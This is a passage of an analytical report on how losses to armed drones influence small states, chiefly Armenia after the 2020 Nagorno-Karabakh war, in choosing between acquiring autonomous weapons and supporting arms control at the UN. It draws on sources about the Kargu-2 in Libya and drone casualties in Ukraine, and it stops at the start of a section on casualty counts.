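# How drone losses affect small states' choices between autonomous weapons and arms control

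## Drones, autonomy and the choices open to a small state

An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects a target and applies force to it without further human action. Governments have met in Geneva since 2014 to discuss whether to restrict such weapons. Over the same period, remotely piloted armed drones, which are simpler, changed the course of several wars. States that have lost soldiers, equipment or territory to drones, or fear that they will, must now decide what to do about both kinds of weapon.

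Armenia is the clearest example. In November 2020 it accepted a ceasefire with Azerbaijan after a short war over the disputed enclave of Nagorno-Karabakh. Axios reported that week that Azerbaijan had dominated the fighting partly because its cheap armed drones destroyed Armenia's tanks. After a defeat like that, a government has to decide what to buy and what its diplomats should ask for at the United Nations.

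Drone losses might push a small state towards autonomous weapons, to catch up, or towards a treaty, to restrain stronger enemies. The same government can also do both. To find out which happened in a given country, we need to know what kind of drone it bought and what its vote at the UN committed it to, and neither is easy to determine.

### From remote piloting to autonomy

A remotely piloted drone is an uncrewed aircraft that a person steers and orders to attack over a radio link or a cable. Some, like the Turkish Bayraktar TB2, fire missiles and fly home. A loitering munition circles over an area and destroys itself by striking a target. It may be remotely piloted or autonomous, because the name describes only how it attacks, not who decides. James Vincent, a journalist whose article Rešlová reprints in *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, describes an autonomous one developed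 in the 1980s, the Israeli Harpy. Without modern artificial intelligence, it can wait over an area for up to nine hours, scan for the radar signals of air-defence systems and dive on any it finds.

Onboard target guidance falls between the piloted drone and the Harpy. It is software on the drone that follows a target, usually one chosen by a person, when the operator's link is lost. Armies want it mainly because of jamming, radio interference that cuts a drone's link to its operator or its satellite navigation. The operator marks a vehicle on the screen, and the software keeps it in view and flies the last stretch. If the operator instead tells the software to search a valley for anything that looks like a tank, the same drone becomes an autonomous weapon, though its exterior need not change. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025) point out in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed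 Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* that one loitering munition may switch between attacks that a human authorises and attacks that its software carries out, depending on the mission.

Diplomats have tried to define autonomous weapons by what they can do. The CCW GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025), the UN expert group's draft negotiating text, describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as one that "can identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator intervening in those tasks, even if a person set the target's parameters beforehand. In September 2026 the group's Dutch chair, Ambassador in den Bosch, explained to delegates that the revised wording tests a weapon's capability, regardless of the purpose of its design, according to an automatic United Nations transcript. He also distinguished between a particular formation that the attackers have identified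 themselves and a class of targets within which the weapon makes its own choice. A drone sent to find "tanks" counts as autonomous under this distinction.

Under a literal capability test, an army that owns a drone with an autonomous mode owns an autonomous weapon, even if it always flies the drone by hand. The United States prefers to define autonomous weapons by function, meaning whether people rely on them to select and engage targets. It has argued against definitions based on how sophisticated the software is, because progress would soon make them obsolete. Simmons-Edler and colleagues report that critics consider the American wording broad enough that it could cover naval mines and heat-seeking missiles.

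### The Kargu-2 in Libya

The best-known attempt to identify an autonomous attack in a real war concerns the Kargu-2, a small quadcopter that the Turkish state-owned company STM builds to dive onto its target and explode. In 2019 forces loyal to the commander Khalifa Haftar attacked Tripoli, the seat of Libya's UN-backed government. Turkey came to the government's aid, and in March 2020 the government went on the offensive. The UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021), which monitors the arms embargo, reported that combat drones or "lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2", along with other loitering munitions, had "hunted down and remotely engaged" convoys and soldiers as Haftar's troops retreated. The Panel added that the autonomous systems "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" to an operator.

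The Panel claimed less than the newspapers, which took its report to mean that robots had hunted people on their own for the first time. Its sentence joins piloted drones and autonomous weapons with an "or", so it doesn't attribute any particular strike to a Kargu-2. As Vincent noted, a weapon programmed to work without a link to its operator may still have had one throughout. The passage gives no date, place or number of victims for any Kargu-2 attack. It also gives no source for the statement about autonomy, although a footnote to the next sentence, on jamming, cites a confidential source. The annex on the Kargu-2 is an infographic. Elsewhere the Panel lists the drone among Turkey's breaches of the embargo and says it identified the transfer on 27 May 2020. This is evidence that the drone reached Libya, but not of how anyone used it there.

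In the full paragraph, the Panel's phrase "significant casualties" comes directly after a mention of the Pantsir S-1 air-defence systems of Haftar's forces, so it most naturally refers to those systems. Vincent took it to refer to Haftar's forces in general.

Turkish officials denied the story. Ismail Demir, then the head of Turkey's defence procurement agency, said the drone attacks only targets its users have determined with certainty, but also that Turkey could field the autonomous capability, according to TurDef's *Demir Denies UN Report*. STM's chief executive told Nikkei Asia that an operator presses a button and can cancel the attack, according to the EurAsian Times. Both men had reasons to say so, but STM also had reasons to advertise machine learning that picks out vehicles and people. In *Libya's UAV Strike Should Galvanize Efforts to Do Something About Autonomous Weapons*, the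 UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, is about equally wary of contractors' claims of artificial intelligence and denials from those who use the weapons.

A better-placed witness probably could not have told whether a Kargu-2 attacked autonomously in Libya. Zachary Kallenborn, an analyst of drone warfare, told Vincent that a Kargu-2 "used autonomously will look exactly like a Kargu-2 used manually", because the difference lies in the programming. Someone on the ground sees a quadcopter dive in either case. An engineer with the wreckage may learn what the software was able to do, though UNIDIR doubted that even this would always be clear. Finding out which mode was on would require the drone's logs or a truthful operator. The software may also have only locked onto objects and tracked them through the camera, which UNIDIR likened to a heat-seeking missile. The autonomous mode very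 likely existed, but nobody has shown that it attacked anyone in Libya. The same evidence will be missing wherever an army or a manufacturer announces an autonomous strike and publishes only a video.

### Which states are small

A small state here means one much weaker militarily than the adversary it fears, whatever its population, because this problem depends on the balance of forces. Armenia clearly fits this definition.

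Ukraine, Poland, Saudi Arabia and Pakistan are worth studying because drones, or the fear of them, have shaped their defence planning. But each has money, allies or a deterrent that Armenia lacked in 2020, so their choices are a weaker guide to what a country like Armenia will choose. Ukraine has tens of millions of people and one of the largest armies in Europe, and is small only beside Russia. Poland also fears Russia, but it has NATO's guarantee and has not fought a drone war. Saudi Arabia is far richer than Yemen's Houthi movement, which has attacked it with drones and missiles. The kingdom is more exposed than outmatched, though Iran is a more plausible adversary for it to fear. Pakistan has weaker conventional forces than India, but it has nuclear weapons.

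### What a government can do

A state that has lost to drones, or expects to, can respond in several ways:

- It can buy or build more remotely piloted drones, and do to the enemy what the enemy did to it.
- It can buy defences against drones: jammers, guns, missiles, interceptors. Some of these detect and shoot at incoming aircraft with little or no human action, so a purely defensive purchase may itself be an autonomous weapon.
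- It can acquire autonomous weapons for attack, in the hope that they will work under jamming or make up for a shortage of trained pilots.
- It can look for an ally's protection.
- It can support a binding instrument, meaning a treaty or protocol that creates legal duties, as opposed to a political declaration.

Most governments will combine these options, and sometimes they come as a package. Libya's government had Turkish TB2 drones before 2020, but Haftar's Pantsir systems easily shot them down, according to the UN Panel of Experts on Libya. After a military agreement in November 2019, Turkey brought in frigates, Hawk missiles, anti-aircraft guns and military advisers, and by early 2020 Haftar had lost control of the air. The Panel called Turkey's technology a decisive element in his defeat in western Libya. The government in Tripoli was fighting a civil war, so its case is only an illustration,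 but it did not have to choose between drones, defences and an ally because Turkey supplied both the drones and the defences.

UNIDIR predicted that the first to adopt autonomous weapons would be those willing to try highly imperfect weapons with little concern for the harm they might cause, rather than rich and cautious military powers. Desperation after a defeat could make a weak state willing to do so. The political scientist Michael Horowitz told Axios in 2020 that the overwhelming majority of military spending on AI would not go to lethal autonomous weapons, and that perhaps none of it would. The first part of that forecast may well have been right, but the second now looks wrong. Simmons-Edler and colleagues list loitering munitions from Turkey and Russia among the AI-enabled systems already in service by 2024, and Russia's Lancet reportedly has autonomous targeting.

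A purchase of drones is poor evidence that a government wants autonomy. Piloted drones are cheap and useful, and a state that saw them destroy its tanks has reason to want some. Even if a drone has an autonomous mode, the buyer may have chosen that model for its price or delivery date, or because it has good relations with the seller. A government that does want autonomy may also buy ordinary piloted drones and add target-finding software later, which no contract would show. Better evidence would be a published requirement for weapons that find their own targets, a test of one, or an order permitting soldiers to use that mode.

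### Two forums at the United Nations

The diplomatic record comes from the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) and the UN General Assembly, which make decisions differently. The CCW is a treaty under which states ban or restrict particular weapons through protocols, each binding only the states that accept it. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so a single objector can block a decision. The same rule governs its Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems, which wrote the definition above and is open to all parties. In the General Assembly, every UN member has a vote and resolutions pass by majority. Its resolutions on arms control are recommendations, so they can show where most governments stand but bind no one. ThePrint reported in March 2026 that Russia and the United States, among others, opposed new binding rules. The CCW's conference that November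 closed without a mandate to negotiate them, as Ziegler (2026) reports in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*.

A vote in the UN General Assembly commits a government to little. *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025), the Assembly's resolution of 1 December, calls on the CCW's parties to work towards completing a set of elements for an instrument, "with a view to future negotiations". It sets no limit on developing, buying or using any weapon, so a state could vote for it and still buy autonomous drones without breaking its word. A vote against is also hard to interpret, since a government that depends on a powerful ally may vote as the ally does.

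Joining a consensus in Geneva can commit a state to even less. Turkey, which makes the Kargu-2, gave up nothing when it said on the last day of the expert group's work, in September 2026, that it was ready to accept the final report. In the same statement, its delegate repeated that the group's work should not become a step towards a legally binding instrument, and that nothing in the report should restrict legitimate research and industry.

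States that backed a specific text provide somewhat stronger evidence. In September 2025 Brazil spoke for 42 countries that said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the expert group's draft. *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), from Automated Decision Research, counted more than 70 supporters a year later. These governments went beyond expressing general concern and asked for negotiations, although they too remained free to buy whatever weapons they wanted in the meantime.

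A state can sincerely support a treaty and still buy autonomous weapons, because few of the current proposals would ban them all. The usual proposal is a two-tier approach, which would prohibit some autonomous weapons and restrict the use of the rest. The International Committee of the Red Cross set out a version in 2021, in a statement that Rešlová reprints. It would prohibit weapons whose effects users cannot sufficiently predict and weapons that target people. For the rest, it would require human supervision and limit the kinds of target, the area and duration of use, and the situations in which an army may use the weapon. A Kargu-2 searching for soldiers on its own would fall under the prohibition, while a gun that shoots down incoming drones over an empty stretch of border would probably remain legal.

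## Armenia: defeat in 2020, rearmament and support for rules

Nagorno-Karabakh, a mountainous enclave, lies inside Azerbaijan's recognised borders but had a mostly Armenian population. Armenian forces captured it and a belt of Azerbaijani land around it in a war that ended in 1994. Azerbaijan attacked on 27 September 2020 to take both back. The enclave's own army fought under Armenian command, so most accounts of the war count it and Armenia's army as one force.

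In 2000 Armenia and Azerbaijan spent about the same on defence, roughly $150 million each. By 2020 Azerbaijan, rich in oil and gas, was spending $2.2 billion and Armenia $638 million, according to figures that Calcara, Gilli and colleagues (2022) cite in *Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War*. Azerbaijan spent some of its money on Israeli loitering munitions, and in the summer of 2020 Turkey supplied it with Bayraktar TB2 drones.

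Armenia had prepared to face jets and helicopters. Whelan writes in *The 2020 Nagorno Karabakh War* that it bought second-hand Osa anti-aircraft missile systems from Jordan as late as January 2020, and four Su-30 fighters from Russia. Tartinville and Arakelyan (2026) write in *Towards an Asymmetric Defense Model*, an Armenian think-tank paper, that the country had built small reconnaissance drones for about a decade, but its commanders saw them as artillery spotters. Success may have made the army complacent. After a four-day skirmish in July 2020, an Armenian general boasted that his side had shot down more than a dozen Israeli-made attack drones.

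### Forty-four days

Azerbaijan attacked Armenia's air defences first. It fitted old An-2 biplanes with remote controls and flew them at the Armenian lines as bait. Armenian crews that switched on their radars to track the biplanes revealed their positions, and loitering munitions, TB2 drones or artillery then struck the sites. Turkish equipment reportedly jammed some of the surviving radars, and videos show drones hitting missile systems that were not firing, though their antennas were still turning.

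Many of these systems could have done little against the drones anyway. Hecht (2022) explains in *Drones in the Nagorno-Karabakh War* that the short-range Osa and Strela-10 had a shorter range than the TB2's missiles. The Kub, Krug and S-300 had enough range, but their radars ignored small, slow objects to avoid false alarms from birds. Only the modern Tor seriously threatened the drones, and Armenia apparently had six for the whole enclave.

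How fast the air defences fell is uncertain. Azerbaijan claimed to have hit 61 air-defence targets by 7 October, but two days later it cut the figure to 27. Strikes on air defences continued at a slower pace for the rest of the war.

The first Azerbaijani ground assaults failed. Armenian infantry held its trenches, and its anti-tank missiles knocked out the attackers' armour. But the drones faced fewer anti-aircraft missiles, so they could attack the guns and tanks supporting the infantry from behind the trenches. These attacks did great damage because unguided artillery was the Armenians' main asset, according to *RETEX*, a French study of the war. Of the targets that Azerbaijan filmed its drones destroying, 38 percent were artillery, 28 percent trucks, and 22 percent tanks and other armoured vehicles.

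The drones also cut off the reserves. *The Democratisation of Precision Strike in the Nagorno-Karabakh Conflict*, written during the fighting by two analysts at the London defence institute RUSI, describes strikes on assembly areas, command posts, supplies and units still on their way to the front. The enclave had few roads, and they wound through mountains. CACI Analyst (2021) reported that by the third week ammunition was running low at the front and reinforcements were not arriving. These stages overlapped, as Azerbaijan had fired a ballistic missile at a bridge on the supply route from Armenia as early as 2 October, though the bridge remained usable.

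Drones played no part in the assault that ended the war. About 400 Azerbaijani special forces walked for five days through forests and ravines to Shusha, a town on the heights above the enclave's capital. Fog kept the drones away, so the town's 2,000 Armenian defenders could use their tanks and heavy artillery. The Azerbaijanis beat them in street fighting, using rocket-propelled grenades, portable missiles and artillery support. Armenia accepted a ceasefire on 9 November. It gave up much of the enclave and all the surrounding land, and about 2,000 Russian peacekeepers moved in.

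### Who aimed the weapons

The remotely piloted TB2 has a wingspan larger than an F-16's and carries small guided missiles with a range of 8 to 10 km. In the 2020 war it also found targets for artillery and loitering munitions, and filmed the results.

The Harop is harder to classify. It was developed from the Harpy, an autonomous weapon that hunts radars, and adds cameras that let an operator look for and choose a target. RUSI describes the two weapons together as either homing on radar signals or using infrared and optical sensors, and as able to loiter to "designate their own targets". A Harop could therefore attack an active radar without a guidance link, or a person could steer it onto something else.

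Azerbaijan had about fifty Harops, and it is not publicly known how many of them found their own targets. In at least one attack, people clearly chose the target. An Azerbaijani drone watched a Tor from a safe distance until the crew folded the antenna and drove into a garage, which several loitering munitions then hit. A parked Tor emits no radar signal to home on. But the decoy biplanes made Armenian crews switch on their radars, which gave off a signal that radar-homing weapons could follow. Azerbaijan may well have used radar homing, but nobody has shown that it did.

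Some accounts say the Harpy itself was also used in the war, which would settle the matter. CACI Analyst and a footnote in Calcara and colleagues both name it alongside the Harop. But Calcara and colleagues do not include it in their list of Azerbaijan's drones, and it is also missing from the list in *The Air and Missile War in Nagorno-Karabakh*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. The names Harpy and Harop are easy to confuse, and I would not rely much on reports that the Harpy was used. Armenia lost mostly to drones that people steered.

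### Counting the losses

The best public count of destroyed and captured equipment comes from Oryx (2020), a group of volunteer researchers. They list only vehicles and weapons visible in a photograph or video, so true losses are higher. The list leaves out loitering munitions and portable missiles.

| Destroyed, damaged, abandoned or captured | Armenia | Azerbaijan |
|---|---|---|
| Tanks | 255 | 62 |
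| Infantry fighting vehicles | 82 | 72 |
| Towed and self-propelled guns | 279 | 0 |
| Multiple rocket launchers | 84 | 2 |
| Surface-to-air missile systems | 39 | 1 |
| Trucks, jeeps and other vehicles | 737 | 46 |
| All items, including types not shown | 1,676 | 243 |

By this count, Armenia lost about seven times as much equipment as Azerbaijan. The gap is small for infantry fighting vehicles, which carry soldiers into close combat, and very large for guns and trucks, which normally stay behind the front. This fits RUSI's description of the war, in which Azerbaijan took losses in its assaults and Armenia took them everywhere.

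But Azerbaijan had most of the cameras. A TB2 films what it hits, whereas an anti-tank missile or a howitzer usually doesn't, so Armenian successes left fewer pictures. Azerbaijan also chose which videos to release, and they show no misses. This must explain some of the difference between the two sides' recorded losses, though probably not most of it. Captured equipment is easy for the winner to photograph, and 796 of Armenia's 1,676 items were captures. These show that Armenian units retreated or collapsed, but not whether drones were the reason.

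The entries for destroyed tanks are more informative, because many list the weapon used. Oryx attributes about 85 of some 145 destroyed Armenian tanks to the TB2, 13 to loitering munitions and 23 to Spike anti-tank missiles, and gives no cause for the rest. Among air defences, TB2s destroyed most of the short-range systems, while loitering munitions hit both of the Tors on the list and every S-300 launcher for which a cause is known. These attributions are slightly uncertain, because a TB2 often filmed a strike that another weapon carried out.

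Hecht compared an earlier version of the list with the total that Azerbaijan's president, Ilham Aliyev, announced after the war. Drones accounted for 563 kills, or 75 percent of the photographed destruction. The photographs covered nearly 60 percent of Aliyev's total, so drones definitely destroyed almost 45 percent of what he claimed. Their share was larger if he exaggerated, or if some drone strikes went unpublished, which is likely for trucks far behind the front. Even so, drones averaged only 13 photographed kills a day over the 44 days.

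Deaths were more evenly split between the two sides than equipment losses. In December 2020 Azerbaijan put its military deaths at 2,783, and Armenia's health ministry reported at least 2,718, according to AP's *Azerbaijan says 2,783 troops killed over Nagorno-Karabakh*. Both figures later rose, Armenia's to almost 4,000 including the missing. *The casualties of war*, which compares death registrations with those of earlier years, estimates almost 6,500 excess deaths among people aged 15 to 49: 3,400 in Azerbaijan, nearly 2,800 in Armenia and 310 in the enclave. Covid-19 was spreading at the time, which makes such estimates less certain. Even so, the similar death tolls suggest that Azerbaijan's army did more than follow its drones to victory.

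### What decided the war

Uzi Rubin, who founded Israel's missile defence organisation, gave drones most of the credit for Azerbaijan's victory. In *The Second Nagorno-Karabakh War* (2020), he called it the first conflict in which uncrewed aircraft overwhelmed a conventional ground force. He suspected that electronic warfare, which blinded Armenia's radars, was the key to the drones' success. Oryx, which counts military equipment losses, went further in *A Monument of Victory* (2021), writing that Nagorno-Karabakh would probably still be in Armenian hands if Azerbaijan had not had the TB2 drone.

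The military analyst Michael Kofman (2020) disagreed, arguing that the war mostly confirmed the old lesson that air power devastates a large ground force with poor air defence. He called the drones "an evolution more so than a revolution".

Calcara and colleagues make the fullest case for this view. They describe air warfare since the 1960s as a contest between hiding and finding. Weapons have become so lethal that an enemy can usually destroy whatever he finds. Aircraft must avoid detection, and air-defence crews must detect them without exposing themselves for too long. Winning takes training, jamming, good sensors and coordination between many kinds of unit. Drones face the same demands as other aircraft, and because they are slow, they are vulnerable when poorly supported.

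From this they predicted that drones would not give attackers a general advantage, make weak states equal to strong ones, or end close combat. They checked these predictions against the wars in Libya, Syria and Nagorno-Karabakh. The fighting at Shusha supports the prediction about close combat. The other two are more contestable.

Their best evidence on whether drones favor attackers is that opponents shot down some of the same drones in Libya and Syria. Armenia's failure therefore needs a local explanation. They cite obsolete missiles, weak jammers, badly trained crews, and sensors that did not share data, so that one system might detect a drone without alerting another that could have hit it. The drones became less effective when Armenia fielded better equipment late in the war. A Russian-made jammer, the Polye-21, disrupted them, though CSIS notes that this lasted only four days.

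Libya is an imperfect comparison, however. In Syria in early 2020, Turkey used TB2s together with jammers and reportedly destroyed around seven Pantsirs, the same type that had shot down TB2s over Libya. Modern air defence evidently does not guarantee safety against well-supported drones. This fits the theory of hiding and finding, but for a government deciding what to buy, it means that a few good missile systems will not be enough.

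Analysts also disagree about how far Armenia's soldiers could have saved themselves. Calcara and colleagues point to troops who moved in daylight, in the open and without air defence, and kept doing so for days after the danger was obvious. Hecht thinks better discipline would have helped little. Most of the terrain was bare, and drones with several kinds of camera found equipment that crews had hidden under nets and in small woods. An army that stays hidden also can't bring up reinforcements or counterattack. If he is right, a small state needs weapons that can shoot down drones over its moving units, and these cost far more than training and camouflage. I find him more convincing on the reserves, which had to use the roads, than on the soldiers whom the videos show standing in groups.

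On whether drones make weak states equal to strong ones, Calcara and colleagues observe that the richer side, Azerbaijan, had the drones. Turkey also helped Azerbaijan. Turkish commanders reportedly oversaw the drone campaign, Turkish F-16s that stayed in Azerbaijan after an exercise may have deterred Armenia from using its Su-30s, and Syrian fighters sent by Turkey took part in ground assaults. Russia, Armenia's ally, did much less. It kept a powerful jammer at its base in Gyumri, Armenia, and Russian media reported that nine TB2s came down nearby. Whelan believes the war might have gone differently if Armenian forces had been able to use the jammer.

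All this is true, but Azerbaijan couldn't afford a first-class air force, and drones let it do much of what once took a great power's air force. Kofman himself wrote in the same article, which Russia Matters also carried, that small and middle powers can now get air power at a steep discount. Whelan compares Poland's purchase of a set of six TB2s, with ground equipment and training, for $67 million to Australia's agreement to buy twelve American MQ-9Bs for $1.6 billion. Armenia had hardly any drones, so they did not help it catch up with Azerbaijan.

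The published response has dealt more with the framing than with the facts of the war. *The drone revolution?*, a later article, adopts Calcara and colleagues' division of analysts into proponents and sceptics, but objects that it leaves little room to combine the two views. Four of the original five authors repeated their argument in *Military drones, air defence, and the hider-finder competition in air warfare* (Calcara, Zaccagnini and colleagues, 2023), applying it to armed drones of the TB2's class, which they consider inherently vulnerable to air defences. The 2022 article also focused on large drones of the current generation, so neither offers much evidence about the thousands of small, cheap drones that many armies are now buying.

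The evidence suggests that Azerbaijan needed drones to win on this scale but could not have won with drones alone. Its earlier artillery duels with a dug-in enemy had gained it very little. In 2020, drones were destroying the enemy's guns and supplies, but Azerbaijan's infantry still had to take the ground and suffered very heavy casualties.

### What Armenia bought

Armenia was still in danger after the defeat. Fighting broke out again in September 2022, this time along the border, and TB2s helped destroy two Armenian S-300 batteries (Janovsky, Dan et al., 2022). A year later Azerbaijan took the rest of Nagorno-Karabakh, and the region's Armenian population fled. Russia, by then at war in Ukraine, did not intervene.

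Armenia's defence budget reached about $1.7 billion in 2025, compared with $4.94 billion for Azerbaijan, according to Tartinville and Arakelyan. Small Wars Journal's *Defense Strategy in a Post-Artsakh Armenia* (2026) cites lower figures of about $1.5 billion and $3.7 billion from SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute. By either estimate, Armenia spends more than twice what it did in 2020 but still far less than Azerbaijan. Armenia planned a moderate cut for 2026.

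Russia used to supply nearly everything. Its share of new purchases has since fallen sharply, and Armenia now buys from several countries:

- India has supplied Pinaka rocket launchers, howitzers and air-defence systems. Small Wars Journal also mentions a reported deal for 8 to 12 Su-30 fighters, worth $2.5 to 3 billion. That is more than a year's defence budget, and Tartinville and Arakelyan do not mention it in their August 2026 survey, so it is best to treat it as unconfirmed.
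- France has supplied Caesar self-propelled guns and Ground Master 200 radars. In May 2026 the two countries signed a strategic partnership that extends their defence cooperation to drones and artificial intelligence.
- The United States is the source of the V-BAT, a drone that takes off vertically and needs no runway. Armenia acquired it in February 2026.
- China has supplied the CH-4B, a large armed drone similar in role to the TB2, and the ASN-301, a loitering munition that attacks radars.

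Armenian companies make drones too, and the government now gives private firms contracts and money that it used to keep for a few enterprises close to the ministry. Davaro, the largest of these firms, showed six systems at a parade in Yerevan on 28 May 2026. Its Dragonfly loitering munitions have advertised ranges from several dozen kilometres to more than 120. Another firm, Aerodynamics, showed a truck that launches six loitering munitions with a range of up to 60 km. Feron and others build FPV drones, small aircraft that a pilot steers into the target using the onboard camera. Some trail a fibre-optic cable, which lets them resist jamming without autonomy.

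Parades and brochures are weak evidence of what an army can do in war. Tartinville and Arakelyan, who are sympathetic to the effort, warn that most of the domestic loitering munitions are new, that their reliability under jamming is still limited, and that the firms still have limited capacity for mass production. It isn't clear how many FPV drones the army wants or what it wants them for.

Air defence has a similar weakness. Armenia has new radars and missiles, and Davaro makes a drone that intercepts other aircraft, but the network to connect them is still under development. Drones got through in 2020 partly because the air defence systems did not share data, even though nearly all of those systems were of Soviet or Russian design. Connecting French radars to Indian missiles and Armenian drones will be harder.

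### Policy and advice

The government's official reform plan for 2024 to 2035 provides for a more professional army, better training, closer compatibility with Western standards, modern weapons and territorial defence. As Tartinville and Arakelyan describe it, the plan contains no commitment to autonomous weapons.

Their own proposal, which is not government policy, goes well beyond this. They want a drone force in three layers. Cheap FPV drones would fight within 10 km of the front, loitering munitions would attack reserves and supplies 10 to 80 km behind it, and long-range drones would threaten targets deep inside Azerbaijan, including the energy industry that pays for its army. The largest share of the money would go to systems costing up to €50,000 each, and only a little to those above €200,000. They take the model from Ukraine and Iran, which both used masses of cheap drones against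 enemies with stronger air forces.

Two analysts who studied the 2020 defeat closely want Armenia to spend heavily on drones, but they do not ask for weapons that choose their own targets. They think quantity matters more than sophistication, and they value autonomy mainly as a way to keep a drone flying under jamming. One French drone they recommend, the Rôdeur 330, has a range of about 500 km but stays in contact with its operator for only 80 km. Beyond that it navigates by camera, which suits it to fixed targets such as air bases. If a person has chosen the air base before launch, the drone navigates there by itself but does not select the target.

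### How much autonomy Armenia has

By the same test, most of Armenia's purchases provide no evidence that it wants autonomous weapons. Small Wars Journal credits the V-BAT with software that helps it cope with jamming, a much more limited function than deciding whom to attack. The Armenian company Zeel AI comes closer to building an autonomous weapon. It is developing loitering munitions with a claimed range of 250 km and emphasises "autonomous operation" and navigation without GPS. The munitions are unfinished, and "autonomous operation" could describe the flight, the choice of target or both.

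The Chinese ASN-301 is the strongest candidate, although it has attracted much less attention. Armenia calls its versions Vorot-1 and Vorot-2. They have a declared range of at least 280 km, carry a warhead of about 30 kg and can fly for up to four hours. Tartinville and Arakelyan call them anti-radiation munitions, which home in on radar signals, but do not explain how much an operator controls. If the Vorots work like the Harpy, Armenia already owns an autonomous weapon of a kind that Azerbaijan may have used against it in 2020.

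### Azerbaijan after victory

Azerbaijan was already stronger than Armenia in 2020, so it does not fit the definition of a small state, but it is a useful contrast because it fought the same war and won. If countries bought drones because they had been defeated by them, Azerbaijan should have behaved differently from Armenia.

Azerbaijan has kept its TB2, Harop and SkyStriker drones and is investing more in FPV drones and loitering munitions. It has also ordered about 40 JF-17 fighters from Pakistan, and Turkey is helping it modernise its Su-25 attack aircraft and arm them with cruise missiles. Azerbaijan evidently doesn't believe that drones have replaced crewed aircraft, even though drones helped it win the 2020 war.

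Both sides concluded that drones work, and both bought more. The main difference between them is money. Azerbaijan can add drones to an air force, whereas Armenia's analysts recommend drones because the country can't afford an air force. Azerbaijan's drone programme began long before 2020, in the years after it lost Nagorno-Karabakh to infantry and artillery. Defeat may well push a country to look for new weapons, but a country can want drones without having suffered from them.

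Armenia's defeat probably changed the speed and direction of its purchases. The army largely ignored Armenian drone makers before 2020 and gave them contracts afterwards. But the war in Ukraine gave every army reasons to buy drones, and Russia's failure to help in 2022 and 2023 forced Armenia to find new suppliers in any case. The effects of the defeat are difficult to separate from those of these later events.

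### What rules could do for Armenia

The literature on Armenia's rearmament hardly touches on the country's diplomacy. Tartinville and Arakelyan cover doctrine, budgets, suppliers and industry, but neither they nor the article in Small Wars Journal mention arms control. These analysts do not expect a treaty to protect Armenia, whatever it supports at the United Nations.

The war helps explain why. A ban on autonomous weapons in 2020 would still have allowed Azerbaijan to use its TB2s, because people flew them, and the Harop, as long as an operator chose the target. At most, it would have ruled out radar-homing attacks, and even those would probably be allowed under the two-tier approach, which is strictest about weapons that target people. To address what happened in 2020, Armenia would need limits on armed drones in general, and the talks in Geneva are not about those.

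Armenia could still gain from a treaty if Azerbaijan acquired weapons that found and attacked soldiers on their own, and if the treaty bound both countries. Armenia would give up little by supporting one in the meantime. Azerbaijan would give up equally little by supporting the same treaty, so a vote in favour from either government would be very weak evidence of how it had understood the war.

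## Ukraine: what drones have destroyed and what remains disputed

Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022 with far more aircraft, armour and artillery than Ukraine had. Both armies took and lost large areas that year, but the front has moved slowly since late 2023, and small drones now dominate it. Most are first-person-view drones (FPVs) flown by human pilots. A speaker in CSIS's *The Russia-Ukraine Drone War* put their average cost at $200 to $1,000 and their range at 5 to 15 km. Poland paid as much for each of its TB2s as 11,000 FPVs would cost at $1,000 each. Ukraine is therefore a better guide than Nagorno-Karabakh to what a poor army can do with drones, if the published numbers are roughly right.

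### What share of losses drones cause

The estimates below come from sources with different vantage points. AzVision's *Drones caused 3 out of every 4 Ukraine war casualties* (2026) reports an estimate that Latvia's intelligence service published in January 2026. Meduza's *The weapons of tomorrow* (2025) cites Ukrainian estimates. Horowitz, Dumbacher and Kahn, in *How Ukraine's Drone Innovation Reversed Russia's Momentum*, count only casualties in the kill zone, the strip along the front that drones watch and attack constantly. The Ukrainian news site Euromaidan Press gives the highest figure. Jack Watling of RUSI estimated equipment losses. The Institute for the Study of War's *Russian Drone Innovations are Likely Achieving Effects of Battlefield Air Interdiction* reports that Serhiy Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian expert on radio warfare, obtained data from a medical facility near the besieged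 town of Pokrovsk.

| Losses counted | Date | Drones' share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Killed and wounded, both sides | January 2026 | 70–80% | Latvian intelligence, in AzVision |
| Battlefield losses, both sides | 2025 | over 70% | Ukrainian estimates, in Meduza |
| Casualties in the kill zone | mid-2026 | 75–85% | Horowitz and colleagues |
| Russian casualties | July 2026 | up to 90%, FPVs alone | Euromaidan Press |
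| Russian tanks, vehicles and other hardware | 2024 | two-thirds | Watling, RUSI |
| Injured Ukrainian soldiers and civilians near Pokrovsk | mid-2025 | 70%, FPVs alone | Beskrestnov, in Institute for the Study of War |

The agreement among these figures is weaker evidence than it seems. In October 2025 the analysts Rob Lee and Shashank Joshi discussed the 70 to 80 percent range in ChinaTalk's *Ukraine's Drone War* and found no clear source for it. Latvia supports Ukraine, and its intelligence service probably relies partly on Ukrainian reports. Beskrestnov's figure comes from an identifiable but narrow sample of people who reached one facility alive, in a sector where Russian forces were using drones to hunt vehicles on the supply roads.

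Ukraine's official figures are also hard to reconcile. President Zelensky announced that drones had struck 35,000 Russian troops in December 2025 (Kabachynskyi, *Ukraine's Drone Strikes Hit Up to 100,000 Russian Troops in Late 2025*). Ukraine's commander-in-chief, Oleksandr Syrskyi, estimated Russian losses from all causes in 2025 at 416,550, or about 34,700 a month. Unless losses in December were much higher than average, almost none could have come from artillery, mines and bombs. More likely, the counts use different methods, or the drone count includes some soldiers more than once.

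Estimates of the share of casualties who died vary even more. Syrskyi's figures imply 26 percent for 2025. A study described in ArmyInform's *Russia loses more than it mobilizes* (2026) put the share at 56 percent by late 2025, and Euromaidan Press thought two-thirds possible for June 2026. Drones may well have raised the share, since stretcher parties and ambulances can't move safely under constant observation. Several European governments also linked a rise in Russian deaths to drones, according to Ukrinform's *Russia's battlefield losses surge in recent weeks due to Ukrainian drones*. But the size of the rise is unknown.

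### Where the counts go wrong

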